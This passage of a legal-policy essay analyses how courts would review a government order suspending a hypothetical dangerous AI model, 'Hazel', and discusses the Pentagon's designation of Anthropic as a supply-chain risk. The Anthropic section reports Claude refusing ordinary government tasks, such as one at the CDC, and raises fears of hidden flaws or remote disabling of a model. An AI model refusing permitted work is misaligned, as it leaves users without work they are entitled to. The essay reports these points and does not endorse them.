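A second test is worth running even after officials have suspended Hazel. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3.5%, just below the break-even point, and they should lift the order. Most of the $2 billion would build up over weeks, so an order that ended within days would also cost much less. These are good reasons to keep the suspension short and retest immediately.

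The FRONTIER Act's danger threshold concerns a risk, so the Secretary might also avoid the conflict by finding that Hazel creates at least a one-in-ten chance of a $50 billion loss. The Secretary might be 90% sure of that if scientists had measured the test's error rates well. A judge could fairly object that this turns a failed proof into a successful one by rewording it. The 14% mostly reflects officials' ignorance about Hazel, which is different from knowing that a model will cause a disaster one time in seven.

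The Secretary's best answer would be the Supreme Court's Benzene case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, 1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of its evidence of harm came from much higher exposures, and the agency assumed that no exposure was safe. The court struck down the new limit. Four justices wrote in the main opinion that OSHA had to show it was at least more likely than not that the old limit left a significant risk.

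The risk itself could be far below 50%. The justices suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant and that one in a billion clearly wasn't. They didn't demand scientific certainty and allowed cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. OSHA later estimated the risk numerically and adopted the same limit in 1987. So the case supports acting on a small risk, but only after an agency has seriously tried to measure it.

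### Objections to acting on a low probability

The $50 billion estimate for the disaster's cost is uncertain. If the true figure were $10 billion, the agency would spend $2 billion to prevent an expected loss of $1.4 billion. The order is worth its cost only if the disaster would cost more than about $14 billion. It is also possible that no competent criminal would ever use a dangerous model. If only one dangerous model in five led to the disaster, the chance of disaster would fall from 14% to about 3%, and officials should leave Hazel on sale.

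The starting estimate of 2% is the weakest number. An official who started at 0.5% would reach only 3.9% after the same positive test, and so shouldn't act. There may be no good way to choose between 0.5% and 2% for a new kind of model. Officials can at least write down their estimate and their reasons before they see the result, so that nobody can adjust the estimate afterwards to justify an order.

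A low threshold is also easy to abuse. An official with a grudge against Hazel's developer could lower the break-even probability to 0.2% by imagining a $1 trillion disaster. Almost any alarming anecdote would then justify an order. A more-likely-than-not test is much harder to manipulate, because imagining a bigger disaster doesn't make it more probable.

False alarms also build up when an agency tests many models. If it tested 30 safe models a year, it would have a 96% chance of wrongly suspending at least one (1 − 0.9^30), and on average it would wrongly suspend three, at a cost of $6 billion. The policy could still be worthwhile. Out of 100 models, two of them dangerous, the agency would suspend about 11 at a cost of $23 billion and prevent $80 billion in losses. But developers of safe models would bear most of the cost of the suspensions, and they could reasonably complain if nobody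 compensated them.

That sum is also only right if the errors are unrelated. If the test wrongly counts ordinary security work as an attack, it could flag every good coding model at once. Suspending them all together would do more harm than the total from suspending each one separately, because customers would have no good model to switch to.

These objections justify requiring more proof from the agency the longer an order lasts, but not making it wait until it is 50% sure when a disaster could happen tomorrow. The contracting rules already require more proof for debarment than for suspension. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding for each 90-day renewal, but it doesn't raise the standard of proof. Congress could require adequate evidence for the first 45 days and "more likely than not" for anything longer, which would give Commerce six weeks to run a second and third test.

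### How courts treat uncertain evidence

A court reviewing a final order under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether it was arbitrary or capricious. The classic explanation of this test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency fails if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

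In *State Farm*, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials said they were no longer sure the rule would save lives, because manufacturers planned to install belts that passengers could easily detach. The court held that uncertainty alone didn't justify dropping the rule, and that officials should have considered requiring airbags. Commerce would make a similar mistake if it suspended Hazel completely without considering a filter that blocked only hacking requests.

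The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was much more thorough, but it also lost in court because it hadn't properly considered milder measures. It spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all uses of asbestos, which few people doubted was deadly. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the statute required the "least burdensome" adequate measure, and the EPA hadn't properly assessed options short of a ban. The judges also criticised the EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, and for parts of the ban that would cost $200–300 million to save about seven lives.

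Section 8 has no least-burdensome requirement, so a developer would have a weaker argument than the asbestos companies had. Many environmentalists thought the asbestos decision demanded an impossible amount of analysis, and Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. The decision would be a poor model for an emergency law, though the judges' point about substitutes is sound.

The DJI ruling makes comparisons with rivals less useful to a developer. DJI complained that the Pentagon hadn't listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same Chinese status. Garcia replied that an agency must explain why it departs from its own earlier decisions, but can act against one company without first investigating every similar one. Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report might therefore have failed as a complaint about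 unequal treatment.

This gives Commerce a bad incentive to avoid testing rivals. If it tests one, gets the same result and does nothing, it has to explain the difference in treatment, but it may not have to explain anything if it never runs the test.

European courts have been more willing to accept action on incomplete science. The EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, even though its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the court upheld the ban, ruling that authorities needn't wait until the reality and seriousness of a danger are fully apparent.

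It also required the authorities to make the best scientific assessment they could, barred them from acting on a purely hypothetical risk, and required them to have proper scientific reasons for rejecting their experts' advice. One positive test on Hazel might meet those conditions if officials understood the test's error rate, but speculation about what a future model might do wouldn't.

The June order against Fable and Mythos would have been harder to challenge on any of the American grounds, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. A developer can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal power or violated the Constitution, but can't argue only that the evidence was weak.

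### Hearings and secret evidence

The Constitution gives companies some protection even when a statute provides no hearing. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national-security grounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence, and a chance to reply. The court didn't require the government to reveal classified evidence, and it didn't review whether the wind farms were dangerous.

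When a company gets to reply also matters. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, was on the same Pentagon list as DJI. Judge Garcia held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and heard its reply before deciding. The government had argued that national security justified doing this afterwards, and that companies given a warning might hide their links to the Chinese state. Garcia wanted a specific reason to expect this from Hesai, which was publicly traded and already knew of the Pentagon's interest. Hesai didn't have to prove that its reply would have changed the outcome.

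DJI had lost a similar claim four days earlier. It argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its business, but it was still the market leader. Hesai pointed out that the label automatically barred it from certain government contracts. A developer whose model Commerce suspends should find it easier to show a protected interest than either company did, because the suspension stops it from selling its own product.

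Courts allow officials to act before giving notice when notice would defeat the purpose of the action. One of the precedents in the Hesai case involved a yacht that its owner could have moved, hidden or destroyed if warned of the seizure. A developer about to publish a model's weights could similarly release them before the government acted.

The FRONTIER Act appears to go further than *Ralls*. The developer's right to see "all information on which the Secretary relied" has no exception for classified material, although other parts of the bill do protect secrets. The omission could be deliberate or an oversight, and Commerce would probably argue that the usual secrecy rules still apply. If they do, a large developer might be able to see the classified evidence by sending employees with security clearances. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according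 to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A small developer might have to rely on a cleared lawyer who couldn't tell it what the evidence was.

Secrecy can hurt the government too. In the Pentagon's report on DJI, officials blacked out everything below the heading of the section on how the company contributed to China's defence industry. The trial judge filled the gap with facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia sent the case back, because a court must judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave. The trial judge may now read the secret version in private and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

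In Hazel's case, Commerce would do better to base the finding of danger on test results, which the developer can examine and challenge. It could then use secret intelligence only for a narrower point, such as whether a criminal group was close to using the model.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The biggest recent dispute over deference was about whether an AI company was a reliable supplier, not whether its model was dangerous to the public. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department formally did so on March 3 under two statutes, so Anthropic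 challenged the designation in two courts.

Anthropic won in California on August 27. One statute covered the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system, and Judge Rita Lin held that an open argument over contract terms was nothing like sabotage. The government had set out its reasoning in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth's announcement.

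The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, though the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to use it. A single meeting with Anthropic's engineers could probably have corrected the original mistake. This is the best practical argument for a hearing, which would have improved the decision as well as being fair to the company.

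The record also contained no discussion of milder measures, which the statute required Hegseth to consider. The risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own rules assigned it to someone else. The day after the designation, the negotiating official emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary, that Anthropic should have had notice first, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

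The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On September 25, two of three judges upheld the designation under a statute that refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern because the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On due process, the judges thought it was enough that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and let it contest the decision afterwards.

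*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) quotes the majority as giving "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security. The majority also read "manipulate" in the statute to include controlling a product openly and with good intentions, so the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now make a supplier a security risk.

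The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the statutes define the risk differently. But the judges also saw the same relationship very differently. One of the tasks Claude refused was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin saw this as a fault that Anthropic had quickly helped to fix, while the majority in Washington saw refusals of this kind as evidence that the Pentagon couldn't rely on the product.

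The courts differed in how much they trusted the government, and commentators disagree about which was right. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that national security can't end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. The title of Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* suggests a better dividing line. Officers know more than judges about what an army needs from its software, but they are no better at judging whether a stated reason is the real one, and Lin had emails and dates as evidence on that question.

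On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, describing what Anthropic stood to lose as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Even on a fast schedule, the ruling came 200 days after filing, more than twice as long as a final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts without renewal. A developer challenging such an order might therefore win only after it has ended, unless the judge suspends it early.

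The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerned what the Pentagon buys for itself, and courts have long given the government wide freedom as a customer. The ruling shouldn't be read as approval for banning dangerous models on thin evidence. The Pentagon also objected that Claude would do too little. A Commerce Secretary who suspended Hazel for doing too much would be stopping everyone else from buying it, and would need to prove a different kind of danger. Government lawyers will certainly still quote the ruling's passages on deference.

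### What the agency's file should contain

To give an order against Hazel a good chance of surviving in court, Commerce would need a file along these lines:

| Part of the file | Hazel's case |
|---|---|
| A signed and dated finding by the official whom the statute names | The Secretary's reasons, in the terms that section 8 uses |
| The danger, and how sure the Secretary is | At least a one-in-ten chance of a $50 billion loss, which the Secretary thinks is more likely than not to exist |
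| The test evidence | The version tested, its settings, every run, and how scientists measured the 80% and 10% rates |
| The starting estimate and its weak points | Why officials chose 2%, and a note that below about 0.5% the order wouldn't be worth its cost |
| The developer's best objection, with an answer | A claim that the test confuses repairing software with attacking it |
| Milder measures | Blocking hacking requests, or allowing only approved customers, with a reason for rejecting each |
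| Rival models | Results from the same test, and where Hazel's users would probably go |
| Reasons for any secrecy or lack of warning | Why a day's notice would have made an attack more likely, with an unclassified summary of any secret evidence |
| Conditions for lifting the order | An independent second test that finds nothing |

Commerce couldn't assemble all of this on the first evening, and a provisional order doesn't require it to. That night it could record the test result, the starting estimate, the reason for skipping a warning, and why a filter wouldn't be enough. It could add the developer's objections, the rivals' results and the second test before the final order. Officials should date each addition accurately, because a judge will notice if the reasons came after the decision.
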